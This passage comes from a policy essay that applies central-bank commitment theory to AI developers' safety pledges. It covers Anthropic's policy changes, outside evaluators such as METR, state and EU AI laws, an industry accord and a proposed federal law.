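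An AI developer fits that description in part. It knows more about its models than outsiders do, and has good reasons to revise thresholds it wrote years earlier. Under a notice rule, it could loosen a safeguard only for models it had not yet begun to train, or only after a fixed number of months, but it could tighten one immediately. Anthropic currently promises to publish a new version of its policy "prior to or on its effective date", which can mean no notice. It may also change the safeguards described in its risk reports before disclosing the change, which it generally does in the next risk report, three to six months later.

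In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. If it had been required to give even 30 days' notice, it would have had to meet the older standard, delay the model, or admit that it fell short. A six-month notice period would have kept version 2.2 in force until 24 August 2026. That version required security against state-level thieves at a threshold much like the one METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed by 15 July.

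However, notice would restrain a developer less than a central bank, because a developer that drops a safeguard saves money whether or not anyone is surprised. Notice does give others time to object, pass a law or stop relying on the promise. The model also depends on someone collecting the penalty, which doesn't happen for most safety pledges.

### Handing the decision to someone else

Economists have proposed two ways of enforcing a low-inflation promise from outside. The first, which Rogoff suggested in 1985, is for the government to appoint a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the inflation example, a banker who dislikes it twice as much chooses 2% instead of 4%, and the public's loss falls from 8 to 2. A banker who dislikes it four times as much chooses 1%, for a loss of 0.5. Rogoff didn't want the most extreme banker available, because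 that banker would do too little to soften a recession.

The economist Carl Walsh proposed changing the contract of an ordinary central banker. Clayton and Schaab summarise his 1995 paper as showing that a simple inflation target with a penalty for exceeding it can be the best arrangement. In the example, each extra point of surprise inflation is always worth 4 to the bank, so a fine of 4 a point cancels the gain and the bank delivers zero inflation. A fine of 3 a point leaves inflation at 1%. The fine has to equal the bank's gain, and somebody other than the bank has to impose it. New Zealand, for instance, can dismiss its central banker.

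Anthropic has brought in several outsiders but has not given them the final decision. Under its policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, unless the company is relying on its rivals' behaviour as a justification.

| Body | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk reports and regular briefings | Order an outside review, approve the reviewers, and reject a risk report that relies mainly on rivals' risks |
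| Outside reviewers of risk reports | The report with almost nothing removed | Publish criticism, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days |
| METR's embedded team | Internal tools and staff, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Publish findings that Anthropic can't block but can partly redact |
| Accenture, a consulting firm | Access comparable to an employee's | Test models and safeguards, and report incidents |

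The Trust is the closest equivalent to Rogoff's conservative central banker, since its members have no financial stake in the company and can care more about safety than shareholders do. Anthropic also set the Trust up with the right to elect directors, which may matter more than anything in the safety policy. But the Trust mostly asks questions about decisions that executives have made, whereas Rogoff's banker sets the interest rate.

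Unless the Trust asks for an outside review, Anthropic has to commission one only when a risk report both covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The executives, the board or the Trust can decide that a report omits too much. The next report, due by mid-February, could be the first to meet both conditions.

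The embedded evaluators can see the most. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), describes six METR researchers with company laptops and desks. Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms restrict Anthropic more than those for the study of research speed that METR published three weeks later, for which METR says Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

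Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, which is slightly generous. A bank examiner reports to an agency that can fine the bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish its findings, which hurts a developer only if customers, staff or legislators respond. Still, an evaluator inside the company could have told the public in May 2025 whether the insider rule changed because of a drafting error or a missed standard. Most disputes over Anthropic's record depend on facts like this.

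Funding is a weak point. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, and there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. In its own policy, Anthropic warns against reviewers whose success depends entirely on companies like itself. Accenture has many other clients, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

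### What the law can enforce

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some of it a legal requirement. The three main examples differ in how freely developers can rewrite their promises.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law is the first arrangement to make a company's own words enforceable. The fine is far too small by Walsh's standard. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's sales for the smallest company covered, with revenue just over $500 million, and a month's head start for a new model could easily be worth more. Publicity from a lawsuit might deter a company more than the fine would.

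The Californian law also lets a developer rewrite its framework. The developer must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so the explanation can come after the change has taken effect. A company approaching a threshold can lower its own standard and then comply with the lower one. The law may also encourage cautious drafting, because the state can now sue a developer for breaking a promise in its framework.

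Anthropic makes its best-known promises in a policy it describes as voluntary, and says there that it deals with its legal obligations under SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". A breach of the policy is therefore not automatically a breach of the framework that California enforces, although the law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its requirements are close to California's. In June 2026 Anthropic noted that both states already required developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models.

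The European Union goes further by backing its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI with a binding law. The AI Act obliges the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, whatever their frameworks contain. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can still revise its framework under the code, but it must control the risk regardless. The Commission must decide what that duty requires in a given case, and companies will dispute its decisions.

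### A pact among rivals, and a proposed law

Competition gives each developer a reason to break a pledge alone, so a joint pledge ought to work better. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legal duties.

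The model by Han and colleagues includes a type of firm that signs a safety agreement in order to exploit the firms that honour it. In the two-firm table, such a firm earns 76.2 while its partner earns 0.6, and only a sanction changes that. The accord has no sanction unless the signatories' evaluators publish what they find. It may have had one quick effect. Two weeks later, Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, though it had promised embedded evaluators before signing.

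Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled the signing of an order on frontier models in May because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead. In June he signed a revised version that relied on voluntary collaboration with the companies.

Amodei now wants safety measures to be required by law. In his November essay, he argued that a single company breaking ranks could endanger the public even if most others operated safely, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). His outline for a federal law would require companies to assess risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and to give evaluators employee-like access. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block both public release and internal use. The law would also impose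 a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors, and limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block a model would change the two-firm table the most. A sanction worth 26 a round is enough to stop a firm from cheating if it expects its rival to obey the law, but the sanction has to be worth 38 if it expects the rival to cheat. If regulators catch only half of the cheats, both figures double. A $1 million fine is far too small to meet these thresholds, but a developer whose release is blocked could lose the whole prize.

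According to The Decoder, Anthropic's more detailed proposal from June included civil penalties for false statements and a system for assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one. It would also let a federal law override state laws, but only if the federal law was at least as strict. Hashim's criticism of the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October is a reason to wait for the actual text before giving the company credit.

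Rules that bind every American developer would still not cover foreign ones. Amodei proposes slowing China down with export controls on chips, blocks on its use of foreign data centres, and better protection of model weights. These measures would have to work for years, and if they began to fail, American developers would have an obvious reason to argue for looser rules.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. Anthropic's training delay could also end in January, well before any such law could apply to the next model.
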